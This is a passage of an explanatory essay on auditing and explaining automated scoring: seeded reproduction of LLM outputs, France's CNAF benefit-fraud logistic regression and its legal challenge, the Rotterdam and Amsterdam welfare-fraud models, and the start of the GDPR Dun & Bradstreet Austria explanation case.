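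Auditors can reduce the noise without giving up random sampling. The software generates its random choices from a starting number called a seed, and it repeats those choices when run with the same seed in a deterministic mode. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, used the same seed for each pair of patients who differed only in race or sex. In the larger of their two studies, none of 1,386 comparisons showed a difference that survived correction for the number of tests. Their smaller study could have missed a gap of about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions, so the results don't prove equal treatment. The choice of model and settings mattered far more, with the reference patient, a white man, getting the high opioid dose in anywhere from 6% to 93% of responses. A model at either end of that range could treat pain badly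 even if its answers were perfectly repeatable.

Reconstructing a past decision is harder than running a test twice, because the investigator has to restore the conditions of the original run. Changing the type or number of graphics chips can change the answer even at temperature zero, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). Many servers also save intermediate results from one prompt and reuse them when another begins the same way. In the experiments in *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026), the answer could depend on which results the server had saved, and restoring those results restored the answer. Repeated runs matched in every token when the server did not reuse saved results. A copy of the prompt is therefore not enough to reproduce a decision, and organisations rarely record what a server had saved.

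*Randomness in large language models* (Vilhuber, 2026) concludes that exact reproduction is generally impossible with proprietary models hosted online, partly because companies update them without notice. An organisation that uses one can save each answer as proof of what it was. But an investigator who wants to know which step led an AI agent to a bad decision has to go back to that step, change something and run the agent again. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) found that a model on a local machine, handling one request at a time with a fixed seed, replays exactly. An investigator can then rerun a refused application with one fact changed and know that any difference in the answer came from that change, whereas a hosted model may give a different answer even if the application stays the same.

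## A learned score with published weights: French family benefits

The one-line credit score was a made-up example, but France uses a real learned score with a formula short enough to print. The Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (CNAF) is the national agency that oversees the local offices paying family, housing and low-income benefits to 13.8 million households. In January 2026 it began using a new model to estimate which households are most likely to have been overpaid. Inspectors use the estimates to choose whose files to check. CNAF has published the model's inputs and their weights. 25 organisations are asking France's highest administrative court to stop the scoring.

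Fewer than 1% of CNAF's checks come from the score, as CNAF stresses, but 92% of its 31.5 million checks in 2024 were automatic corrections based on data from other bodies. The previous version of the score led to 166,000 checks that year, including 46% of all in-person checks by inspectors.

### How CNAF built the score

According to CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining Données entrantes » 2026* (2026), inspectors check 6,000 randomly chosen files every year. The agency combined two years of these checks into a set of 12,000 files covering October 2021 to March 2023. In 18% of them, the household had been overpaid by at least €600 over at least six months. The model estimates the risk that a file contains an overpayment of this kind.

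Choosing the files at random is a strength, because a model built on files picked out by an earlier score would partly have reproduced that score's choices. To avoid the same kind of feedback, CNAF also freezes the model for several years instead of refitting it as new checks come in, so the published weights stay correct.

The weights don't show the choice of target group. That group covers only overpayments, although a quarter of the money that CNAF corrected in 2024 was owed to households. CNAF defends this choice by pointing out that about 60% of overpayments are still uncorrected after two years, compared with 10% of underpayments. The target is also much broader than fraud, which inspectors found in 7% of the checks prompted by the score.

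The model has two versions because the system for declaring income changed. Since March 2025 the agency has filled in much of the income declaration itself, using data from employers and other benefit bodies, so households make fewer mistakes. Checks can go back two years, so CNAF uses a version with 17 inputs for the months before the change and one with 11 inputs for the months after it, then averages the two scores, weighted by the number of months in each period. In January 2026 most households had 14 months under the 17-input version and 10 under the 11-input version. By March 2027 the two years will no longer include any months from before the change.

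### From weights to a risk

Both versions use logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no outcome. CNAF says it chose the method because people can understand it. Every input is divided into categories, such as ranges of income, and each category has a parameter. The model adds up the parameters for the categories that a household falls into, adds a constant, and converts the total into a risk between 0 and 1:

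risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−total)), where e is about 2.718

The arithmetic is easier with odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A risk of 20% is odds of 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. In terms of odds, the same formula becomes a multiplication:

odds = starting odds × odds ratio × odds ratio × …

Each input has an odds ratio, which is e raised to the power of the parameter. For example, a parameter of about 0.99 gives an odds ratio of 2.7. One category of each input is the comparison category and has a ratio of 1. The constant gives the starting odds for a household that is in the comparison category for every input.

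The example is a couple with a student child, in which one partner works for low pay and the other has no job. They receive more than €250 a month in *prime d'activité*, a benefit for people in low-paid work, and more than €1,400 a month in benefits altogether. They answered "no" when asked whether they receive alimony. The table uses the odds ratios of the 17-input version and assumes a starting risk of 5%, with all other inputs in their comparison categories.

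| Situation | Odds ratio | Odds so far | Risk so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point (assumed) | – | 0.05 | 5% |
| Partner without a job | 1.3 | 0.07 | 6% |
| Student child | 1.5 | 0.10 | 9% |
| In-work benefit above €250 | 2.7 | 0.28 | 22% |
| Total benefits above €1,400 | 1.9 | 0.53 | 34% |
| Alimony question answered "no" | 1.9 | 1.00 | 50% |

The five ratios multiply to about 19, which takes the risk from 5% to 50%. A family receiving this much in benefits would probably have other ratios to include, but the method would be the same.

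An odds ratio multiplies the odds, but it is easily mistaken for a multiplier of the risk itself, which would put this family's risk at 95%. CNAF makes this mistake in its *Modèle DMDE 2018*, an undated table of the previous model's weights, where it says a ratio of 1.6 means that a large, lasting overpayment is 1.6 times as probable. That is nearly right when the risk is small, but the same ratio raises a risk of 50% to only 62%.

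The odds ratio for an input is the same for every household, unlike the weighting of income in the two-unit network. But the percentage points that the input adds depend on the household's other inputs. In the table, the partner without a job adds about one point because that row comes first. If the row came last, it would add more than six points, and the final risk would still be 50%.

The 5% is only an illustration. With a starting risk of 2% the family would end up at 28%, and with 10% at 68%. CNAF's note gives the odds ratios but not the constant, so nobody can calculate a household's actual risk from the note alone. CNAF also published the model's code. *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l’algorithme d’appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026), a CNAF press kit, states that the code shows the weights and how they combine into a score. *Mémoire en observations*, a court brief from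 La Quadrature du Net, the digital rights group leading the case, confirms that two of the four published programs contain the parameters. Neither document mentions the constant, so it is unclear whether the code includes it.

Inspectors work from a ranking, and within one version the constant doesn't change the order because it multiplies everyone's odds by the same number. It could change the order once CNAF averages the two versions, if CNAF averages risks.

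The averaging also means that a household's score can change even if its circumstances stay the same. The 11-input version has no ratio for a student child or the alimony question, and its other ratios for the couple are 1.3, 2.6 and 2.9, which multiply to 9.8. If this version also starts from 5%, the couple's risk is 34%. Their combined score would then be 43% in January 2026, 36% in December and 34% from March 2027.

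### Why a weight can point the other way from the raw figures

Next to each category's odds ratio, CNAF lists the share of files in that category that were in the target group. The two figures sometimes seem to contradict each other. Households that receive more than €525 a month in family allowances have an odds ratio of 0.8, which lowers their score. Yet 29% of them were in the target group, compared with 19% of households that receive no family allowances.

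Both figures can be right because they make different comparisons. The 29% and 19% describe all the households in each category, including everything else that differs between them. The odds ratio compares households that have the same values for the model's other inputs. Here is an invented example with 2,000 households:

| Total benefits | No family allowances | Large family allowances |
|---|---|---|
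| Lower | 135 of 900 in target (15%) | 12 of 100 in target (12%) |
| Higher | 40 of 100 in target (40%) | 315 of 900 in target (35%) |
| All households | 175 of 1,000 in target (17.5%) | 327 of 1,000 in target (32.7%) |

In each of the first two rows, households with large family allowances are less likely to be in the target group (odds ratio about 0.8). In the bottom row, they are almost twice as likely to be in it, because most of them also have high total benefits, and households with high total benefits tend to have large overpayments.

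Something similar probably explains CNAF's figures. The raw odds of being in the target group are about 1.7 times as high for households with more than €525 in family allowances as for those with none. Many of the households above €525 must be large families that also receive a supplement for poorer families with three or more children, which has a ratio of up to 1.9. They are also more likely to receive over €1,400 in total, which has a ratio of 1.9, compared with 1.5 for totals between €200 and €1,400. These ratios could easily outweigh the 0.8. CNAF explains that the 0.8 is below 1 because it gets most of the income data for family allowances automatically, so there is less for a household to get wrong.

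An input can also raise the score even when the files it applies to are no more likely to be in the target group. Some students tell the agency that they are keeping their student housing over the summer, and this has an odds ratio of 1.8 in the 17-input version. But 17% of these students' files were in the target group, compared with 18% of other files.

The 0.8 therefore describes how the score treats large family allowances, while the 29% describes how often these families are overpaid. Neither figure shows that family allowances cause or prevent mistakes. If CNAF had left total benefits out of the model, the weight for family allowances would probably have been higher, much as the weight for vaccination changes in Lipton's flu example when age is left out.

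### A weight with a misleading name

The alimony question shows that a clearly stated weight can still be easy to misread. CNAF's summary of the model lists alimony as a factor that increases the risk. But its table gives the same ratio, 1.9, to households that declare alimony and households that declare none. Only households to which the question doesn't apply get a ratio of 1.

The alimony question is part of the quarterly income declaration, which people fill in for the in-work benefit or for the *revenu de solidarité active*, France's minimum income benefit. The weight therefore seems to reflect whether a household files these declarations, whatever it answers. This fits CNAF's other figures for the sample, in which 55% of households had answered the question, 40% had received the in-work benefit and 17% had received the minimum income, with some receiving both.

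This changes how much the in-work benefit counts. Suppose a household that receives only €150 a month in housing benefit starts to claim €260 a month in in-work benefit. After a year, it gets the ratio of 2.7 for the in-work benefit. It also gets 1.9 for answering the alimony question and 1.5 because its total benefits are now above €200. Multiplied together, these ratios give 7.7, which would raise a starting risk of 5% to 29%. A reader who looked only at the line for the in-work benefit would expect 12%.

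Even in an interpretable model, the weight given to an event in a person's life may be spread across several parameters. A reader can still work it out, but must know the benefit rules as well as the formula.

The definitions of the inputs also matter, and some are incomplete in CNAF's note. La Quadrature's lawyers found in the code that a student child counts only from the age of 16, a detail missing from the note. They also point out that the note leaves unclear whether income means one person's or the whole household's. The note is inconsistent about households that correct the agency's income figures downwards by more than €150 a month. In one place, the highest ratio in the 11-input version, 2.9, applies to households that have done so in at least two declarations, and in another, in more than two.

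That ratio applies only where a specialist unit has not reviewed the corrections. The ratio is not arbitrary, since 48% of the households concerned were in the target group. But a household whose employer reported too much pay would get the same ratio for correcting the figure. Few people are likely to be affected, since CNAF (2026) reported in April that households accept 96% of the pre-filled declarations without asking for changes.

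CNAF does not publish a margin of error for any of the weights. A recent change in self-employment has a ratio of 1.8 in the 17-input version, but only about 1% of the sample, or roughly 120 files, had such a change. A simple calculation that ignores the other inputs gives a 95% range of about 1.3 to 2.6 for a group of that size. The model applies 1.8 to everyone with a recent change, although the data would also have supported a noticeably smaller or larger ratio.

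### What score leads to a check

The published weights show which inputs the model uses and, apart from the missing constant, how it combines them. Ostmann and Dorobantu's third question is harder to answer because the result that matters to a household is whether an inspector checks its file, and no published score triggers a check.

Each month, CNAF scores every household and gives inspectors a list ranked from highest score to lowest. Inspectors can skip files, for instance to plan visits efficiently, and they also use other information. Since March 2026, they have had to wait at least 24 months between score-based checks of the same household. CNAF therefore describes the decision to check a household as a human one.

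La Quadrature's lawyers reply by citing the minutes of CNAF's own ethics committee, according to which inspectors check almost all of the files in the top 1%. That would be about 138,000 households. The score therefore strongly influences who gets checked, even if an inspector makes the final choice.

A household can use the weights to see what would raise or lower its score. If the partner in the example took a job, the ratio for the couple's working situation would fall from 1.3 to 0.8, and the risk from 50% to 38%, before counting any change in their benefits. But the couple couldn't tell whether 38% was low enough to avoid a check, because that depends on the scores of millions of other households and on how many checks the inspectors have time for.

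### How the weights became public

CNAF refused for years to release the formula it was using. La Quadrature du Net requested documents about the score under France's law on access to administrative documents. According to La Quadrature du Net (2022), CNAF first sent code with almost all the input names hidden. It later released two retired versions, used from 2010 to 2014 and from 2014 to 2018, with six inputs hidden in one and three in the other.

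The director of a local benefits office had defended the score as the opposite of discrimination because "no one can explain why a file is targeted". This was a poor defence, and the claim was also false. CNAF says the 2026 model, a logistic regression, keeps its predecessor's statistical method, so anyone with the weights could have explained a score by multiplying a list of numbers. Scores were hard to explain mostly because the weights were secret.

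CNAF put the code of the new model online on 15 January 2026. According to La Quadrature's brief, CNAF was still arguing in court five days later that the current code should stay secret. At the end of January, the claimants had still not received the weights of the previous model, which had been in use since late 2019 and which they had originally challenged. CNAF's table of those weights is undated but was presumably published later.

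The table helps explain why the previous model was so controversial. It lists about 40 inputs, including nationality, with a ratio of 1.6 for people from outside the European Union. A recent legal dispute with the agency has a ratio of 3.3. Living in an area where many benefit recipients had low incomes also raised the score.

Some of the previous weights are as easy to read as the new ones but much harder to explain. The ratio was 0.3 if the agency had last changed a household member's details one to three months earlier, 1.1 if it had done so four to thirteen months earlier, and 0.4 if fourteen to eighteen months earlier. This pattern may partly be chance.

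For the new model, CNAF excluded nationality, sex and address from the start, along with most data on how people deal with the agency. It kept other sensitive inputs only if the benefit rules could explain a link with overpayments. It also gives a reason for most of the weights. For example, it says a child over 19 raises the score because children of that age are more likely to earn money that their parents forget to declare. The reasons are plausible, but CNAF does not report testing them.

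### The court case

In October 2024, 15 organisations brought case 498440 before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. Their application, which Amnesty International (2024) published in English, challenges CNAF's refusal to withdraw its decision to score beneficiaries. In January 2026, La Quadrature du Net (2026) announced that ten more organisations had joined, including trade unions and European rights groups, and that it expected a public hearing that spring. It is unclear whether the court has ruled.

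The claimants rely partly on an opinion that the Défenseur des droits, France's rights ombudsman, sent to the court in October 2025. La Quadrature reports that the opinion confirmed serious discrimination. It predates the new model's use, so it is weaker evidence against the 2026 version than against the previous one.

The claimants argue that the score is itself an automated decision under European data-protection law, because it largely determines who gets checked. Most of the dispute about the weights, though, concerns discrimination. French law prohibits less favourable treatment on grounds that include family situation and economic vulnerability, unless the treatment serves a legitimate aim by necessary and appropriate means. The claimants go through CNAF's table and argue that any odds ratio above 1 for a category linked to one of these grounds amounts to direct discrimination.

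CNAF replies that it needs this information to work out what people are owed, and that a model of overpayments can't avoid economic circumstances because many benefits depend on income. The claimants have a good answer to part of this, which is that using income to pick people for inspection might disadvantage them in a way that using it to calculate a benefit doesn't, so its use in picking them needs a separate justification. CNAF's stated justification is that it has few inspectors and wants to send them where large errors are most likely.

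CNAF also claims that it excluded every input corresponding to a prohibited ground except economic situation. That claim is hard to reconcile with CNAF's explanation elsewhere in its note that it kept some inputs based on household members' ages. The 17-input version also includes ratios based on what the children do.

But the claimants' test has a technical weakness, because whether a ratio is above 1 depends on the comparison category. For the working situation of a couple, CNAF's comparison category covers single people and some couples with one earner. A partner without a job has a ratio of 1.3, and a couple in which both partners work has a ratio of 0.8. If CNAF had chosen working couples as the comparison, their ratio would be 1, single people would have 1.25 and a partner without a job would have about 1.6. The constant would change to compensate, so every household would keep the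 same score. A court should therefore compare the scores of two specific kinds of household, which the published weights are good enough to show, and ask whether the difference is justified.

The published weights are not enough to show which groups end up with the highest scores. That requires applying the formula to the population, and only CNAF has the data. In an internal study in October 2025, its statistics department used 2024 data to compare recipients with the top 5% of scores to all benefit recipients, under both the previous model and the new one.

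According to the claimants' brief, the study found that these groups were over-represented in the top 5% under the new model: single parents, especially women; households with incomes between zero and the minimum wage; couples with at least one foreign partner; and households where the main recipient or their partner came from outside the European Union. The new model doesn't use sex or nationality, so the over-representation must come through other inputs. For example, foreign households might be more likely to have low or irregular earnings, and single parents might be more likely to receive several benefits. Removing nationality from the formula ensures that two households with the same other inputs get the same score, but it doesn't make high scores equally common among French and foreign households.

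The brief reports that CNAF called its own study unreliable as evidence. It also quotes the agency's point that other ways of choosing files would shift checks onto other people. Under random selection, for instance, inspectors would check more households with no income, because the model gives them lower scores than households with small, changing incomes. This is a fair point about households with no income, but it doesn't justify the extra checks on people with low earnings.

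The claimants argue that the top 5% is a good guide to who gets checked, since checks based on the score reached about 1.9% of households in 2021 and inspectors concentrate on the highest scores. They are probably right that most of the over-representation would remain in that smaller group, but the size of each gap could be quite different. CNAF has said it will measure how often inspectors check each group under the new model, including groups defined by sex, nationality and family situation. Those figures would be much better evidence than the top 5%, because they would include the effect of inspectors' choices.

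## Two Dutch welfare-fraud models opened to inspection

CNAF's score is a list of numbers that a reader can multiply. Rotterdam used a learned model for much the same purpose, choosing which welfare recipients to investigate, but its formula is so long that nobody can tell from it how one input affects the result. Amsterdam later built a model for a similar job and chose a type that people can read. Journalists obtained both models, so comparing them shows how much a readable formula adds.

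Rotterdam pays welfare to about 30,000 people. In 2017 it began scoring them from 0 to 1 using a model built with help from the consulting firm Accenture, and each year it investigated the roughly 1,000 people with the highest scores. Some investigations covered only documents, while others included home visits. The city paused the model in 2021. The national Algorithm Register's *Re-examining benefit recipients* records that Rotterdam has not used it since the start of 2022 and gave up on a replacement because it could not develop one that fitted its policy.

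The newsroom Lighthouse Reports investigated the model with the magazine WIRED. Braun, Constantaras and colleagues explain in *Suspicion Machines Methodology* that it took them nearly two years to get the material. The city released the source code and a list of the inputs, and eventually the trained model. Citing privacy, it refused to release the training data and sent charts of each input instead. The journalists then found that the city had mistakenly included the records behind the charts, without names, in the same file.

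### How hundreds of trees produce one score

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about a person. Each answer determines the next question, and the last leads to an endpoint, called a leaf, that holds a number. Rotterdam's model has 500 trees with up to nine questions each, and the questions draw on 315 input variables. The training procedure, gradient boosting, builds the trees one after another, fitting each new tree to the errors of the earlier ones. To score a person, the software finds their leaf in every tree, adds up the 500 numbers and scales the total to between 0 and 1.

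A small example with two trees shows what this does to the weighting of an input. Suppose a city has investigated four groups of equal size and found these shares of people breaking the rules:

| | Shares a home | Lives alone |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 75% | 55% |
| 30 or over | 30% | 40% |

The overall share is 50%, so everyone starts with 50 points. The first tree has one question, whether the person is under 30. The two younger groups average 65%, so their leaf is +15, and the two older groups average 35%, so theirs is −15. That leaves errors in all four groups. For instance, younger people who share a home now have 65 points but should have 75. The second tree corrects these errors by using both inputs:

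- under 30 and shares a home: +10
- under 30 and lives alone: −10
- 30 or over and shares a home: −5
- 30 or over and lives alone: +5

A younger person scores 50 + 15 + 10 = 75 when sharing a home and 55 when living alone, so sharing adds 20 points. An older person scores 30 when sharing and 40 when living alone, so sharing subtracts 10. The average effect over the four groups is +5, which is not the correct figure for any of them.

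With two trees, a reader can still list every case. The real model has 500 trees, and each makes only a tiny contribution. The web page *rotterdam risk scores*, which lets visitors run the model, shows one tree that anyone can follow. In it, a person had a child before the age of 17.5, has lived at their address for less than 4,550 days, and so on, until they reach a leaf worth 0.0066.

The page can also print the conditions that a person met. One printout lists well over 100 conditions and then the score, 0.6661, but it doesn't show how much any condition contributed. The model returned this score even though the person seems to be impossible, since the conditions put their home in the Noord district, in an "other" district and outside Rotterdam.

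A city would struggle to explain this kind of model in a letter to residents. *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023), written by an advisory committee for the Dutch non-profit Algorithm Audit, considers the Rotterdam case. In its example, the letter would have to state how many trees selected a resident because of their age and how many because of their living situation. With a simple profile, the letter could give an age range and a type of household. The committee concluded that residents had practically no way to object to an explanation based on tree counts, and it advised cities to use simpler methods such as logistic regression.

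### What the journalists learned from altered profiles

The journalists couldn't read the formula, so they tested it by running it. To test the effect of gender, they made two copies of the training records, set everyone to male in one and female in the other, and scored both. Nothing else differed between the copies, so any change in a person's score came from the gender input. They also compared the men and women in the original records. They counted a score as high if it was in the top 10%.

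| Comparison | Original records | Copies with one input changed |
|---|---|---|
| Women compared with men | Average score 0.01 higher | Average score almost 0.02 higher |
| Parents in the high-score group | Almost 1.7 times their share of the records | 1.09 times (with one child) |
| Dutch language requirement not passed | Almost twice as likely to score high | More than 1.5 times as likely |

The two columns differ for the same reason that CNAF's odds ratios differ from its raw percentages. Parenthood itself explains only a small part of parents' high scores, and the rest comes from other inputs that go with it, such as past relationships. Gender itself has a larger effect than the gap between women's and men's scores suggests, because women's other characteristics partly offset it.

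Age had the largest effect. Changing only age moved the average score from 0.45 to 0.559, with younger people scoring higher. The model's inputs include age and the number of days a person has had physical problems, although according to the Algorithm Register, Rotterdam's algorithm does not process information such as age or health status. Someone who relied on the official description would therefore have got even the first of the three questions wrong, and would have needed access to the model to correct the answer.

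Some inputs also meant less than their names suggest. *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), the WIRED article on the investigation, reports that the software turned any caseworker comment into a 1 and a blank field into a 0. A note that someone "shows no desire to achieve results" therefore had the same effect as a note praising their ambition. About half the people in the data had the code 0 for their spoken language, and the city did not know what that code meant.

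Testing inputs one at a time misses the effects of combining them, and there are far too many combinations to test them all. The journalists built a few profiles based on people they had interviewed. They started with a typical 30-year-old man, who ranked 16,815th out of 30,000, where people above about 27,000 risked an investigation. Changing his recorded gender to female raised the rank by 4,542 places. Adding two children raised it by another 2,134, being single after a long relationship by 3,267, and trouble paying bills by 1,959. The resulting profile, a struggling single mother the journalists called "Sara", ranked 28,717th.

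These ranks are estimates, because the journalists simulated the 30,000 scores from an average and a spread that the city gave them. The size of each step also depends on the order of the changes. The general result is still convincing, since the same characteristics raised scores when the journalists applied them to everyone in the training records.

According to the WIRED article, a question about gender can send men and women down different branches, so being male may raise some people's scores and lower others'. There is only a slight sign of this in the published averages. Being recorded as a woman added an average of 0.022 to the scores of people without children and 0.018 to those of people with children. As the two-tree example shows, an average can't reveal how many people's scores moved the other way.

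### What full access did not tell them

The records Rotterdam accidentally released did not identify who had broken the rules. The journalists could therefore show that women got higher scores than otherwise identical men, but not whether women and men with the same score had broken the rules equally often. Without that information, nobody outside the city could tell whether the model was more accurate for some groups than for others.

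They also could not find out how the city had chosen the 12,707 people in the training data. Some came from random checks, some from anonymous tips, and some from campaigns against a particular group, such as all the men in one postcode. If tips uncovered more violations than random checks, and more of the tips were about women, the model would have linked women with violations for that reason alone. About half the people in the training data had broken the rules, compared with around 21% in a random sample.

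The records exposed one serious weakness. They included only 52 people under 27, whereas a representative set of the same size would have had about 880. The model gave its most important input a strong effect at an age for which it had almost no data.

Rotterdam's own evaluation found the model 50% more accurate than random selection. If that refers to the share of investigations that uncover a violation, roughly 32 in 100 would do so instead of 21. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the city's performance graph for the journalists, called the model "essentially random guessing". That is a little harsh if the city's figure is right, but the improvement is small for a system with 315 inputs, 54 of which were caseworkers' subjective judgements.

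### A model made of curves

Amsterdam began designing its model, Smart Check, in 2019. Smart Check screened new welfare applications and picked out those an investigator should look at, whereas Rotterdam scored people already receiving welfare. Amsterdam trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations, according to *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw that the Pulitzer Center republished. The model's 15 inputs included the applicant's total assets, the number of addresses on file and any earlier benefits. The city left out gender, nationality and age.

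Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine. This type of model also uses boosted trees, but each tree can normally use only one input. The software can then merge all the trees about assets into a single curve for assets, and do the same for every other input. The formula is a sum:

total = constant + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅) + a few terms f(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here x₁ to x₁₅ are the inputs, and each of f₁ to f₁₅ is a curve that gives the points for every value of one input. Each optional term at the end is a small table of points for a pair of inputs. The usual formula for converting the total into a risk is the one in CNAF's logistic regression, 1 / (1 + e^(−total)). The main difference is that CNAF's staff divided each input into categories, while an explainable boosting machine learns from the data where its curves should rise and fall.

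The following points are invented, with a constant of −0.10 and only three inputs:

| Input | Lower value | Higher value |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses on file | One: −0.20 | Three: +0.30 |
| Assets | €3,000: −0.15 | €6,000: +0.25 |
| Earlier benefits | Yes: −0.10 | No: +0.15 |

An applicant with three addresses, €6,000 and no earlier benefits has a total of −0.10 + 0.30 + 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.60, which corresponds to a risk of 0.65. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Smart Check flagged applications with a risk above 0.56, so this one would go to an investigator. With €3,000 in assets, the total would be 0.20 and the risk 0.55, just below the threshold.

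The weight the model gives to a difference in assets is the difference in height between the two points on the curve. Between €3,000 and €6,000 it is 0.40, which multiplies the odds by about 1.5 whatever the applicant's other inputs. Where the curve is flat, extra assets make no difference. If a term combines assets with another input, the reader also needs the value of that input, which is identified in the formula. In Rotterdam's model, the effect of an input could depend on hundreds of others.

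The third question also has a better answer for Smart Check than for CNAF's or Rotterdam's score, because Smart Check used a fixed threshold instead of a ranking. A total above about 0.24 gave a risk above 0.56, and an applicant with the curves could see which changes would bring them below the threshold. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* explains that an employee first checked whether a flagged application deserved an investigation.

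### Bias tests and a failed pilot

The city showed its plans to the Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and their advocates. The council objected to the use of age, among other things, and the developers removed it and cut the number of inputs. In March 2022 the council still asked the city to stop, partly because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Openness helped here, but the council could have objected to age from a list of inputs, without seeing any curves.

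Curves also can't show which groups a model wrongly flags most often. For that, the city needed to know which flagged applications had actually deserved an investigation. It ran the first version of Smart Check on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts reinvestigate those it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the original model:

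| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who did not need investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on three measures, but flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrong. When the share of applications that need investigating differs between groups, a city generally can't make all these measures equal. Amsterdam chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. On that measure, the model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one.

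The developers tried to correct this by reweighting the training data. Among past applications that had deserved investigation, they gave less weight to those from non-Western nationals and more to those from Western nationals. They did the opposite among the other applications. The retrained model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of the two groups, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But it treated parents worse than before compared with other applicants, and the gap in the share of flags that were mistakes also grew.

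In 2023 the city tried the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The city wanted fewer investigations, but the journalists found that the model led to more than the old process did and was hardly better at finding applications that deserved one. It was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low, because more than half the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers flagged only around 7% of people. A higher threshold could have fixed the number of flags, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

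The city gives a more favourable account on its research site, openresearch.amsterdam. It reports that Smart Check appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists' account of the performance is more detailed and probably more reliable. However, they depended on the city to run their tests on the real data, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

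"Inconclusive" may be a fair description of the bias results. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied and the model wrongly flagged 120 of the men. If the rate for women were 22% higher, the model would have wrongly flagged 146 of them, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in twelve.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not rule out discrimination. The project manager had wanted another 12 months of testing. The city estimated it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte. The city went back to relying on caseworkers. In its earlier test, they had also been more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

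### Whether readable models are less accurate

Amsterdam's choice of model follows the advice of the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Rudin argues that organisations should build interpretable models from the start instead of explaining inscrutable ones afterwards. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which she co-wrote, goes further and questions whether an inscrutable model is ever necessary for a high-stakes decision. It adds that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model.

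The usual objection to a simpler formula is that it must miss something, and the four groups in the two-tree example show how it can. With one curve for age and one for living situation, the model can do no better than add 5 points for everyone who shares a home. It would then score older people who share at 37.5 and older people who live alone at 32.5, when the true figures are 30 and 40. A two-input term would remove the error, but only if the developers allowed one and the training procedure picked the right pair of inputs.

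Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, point out that this kind of error can be unfair as well as inaccurate. A model with limited complexity is often most accurate overall when it fits the majority and ignores minorities or unusual cases. If older people who share a home were a small group, the curves would mostly fit the younger people, and the model would be even more wrong about the older ones. Rystrøm and colleagues call the trade-off between flexibility and interpretability a technical inevitability. That is true of formulas in general, but an interpretable model may lose very little accuracy on a particular set of records if the inputs rarely depend on one another.

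Recent work on data in tables, such as welfare records, suggests that interpretable models often lose little accuracy. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes explainable boosting machines as comparable in accuracy to XGBoost, the kind of boosted-tree model Rotterdam used. *XNNTab* (2025) says boosted trees achieve state-of-the-art results on such data, ahead of standard neural networks, so the least readable type of model isn't automatically the most accurate. The two papers' statements are compatible, since "comparable" allows for boosted trees being slightly more accurate than explainable boosting machines.

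*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, generally performed best at predicting quantities. The ranking was less predictable for sorting cases into classes, which is what a fraud model does. The comparison is more useful for choosing between readable models than for measuring what is lost by requiring readability. It did show that methods that search for very compact models took much longer to train, though training may become faster. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, a pre-trained model that estimates all the curves for a new dataset in a single pass.

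Comparing the two Dutch models can't settle the dispute, because they scored different people on different data. In both cities, the records were probably a bigger problem than the type of model. Rotterdam's training data put honest mistakes and deliberate fraud in the same category, and Amsterdam admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation. No type of model can recover a distinction that the records don't contain. A city with records like these should start with a readable model, and switch to a less readable one only if that model finds clearly more violations among the same randomly chosen cases.

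## A refused phone contract and the duty to explain the logic

Someone who has just been refused a contract usually lacks the specialist skills and time of the journalists who examined the Rotterdam and Amsterdam models, and has to rely on a legal right to an explanation. In the European Union this right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. A person seriously affected by a solely automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The regulation does not define the phrase. The leading interpretation is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment by the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, about a phone contract that would have cost €10 a month.

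### What the company told its customer

A mobile phone operator in Austria turned down a customer, called CK in the judgment, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet (D&B) had found her creditworthiness too low. She complained to the data protection authority, which ordered D&B to explain the logic of the assessment. D&B challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to disclose more than it already had. It had sent CK a score and told her it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting".

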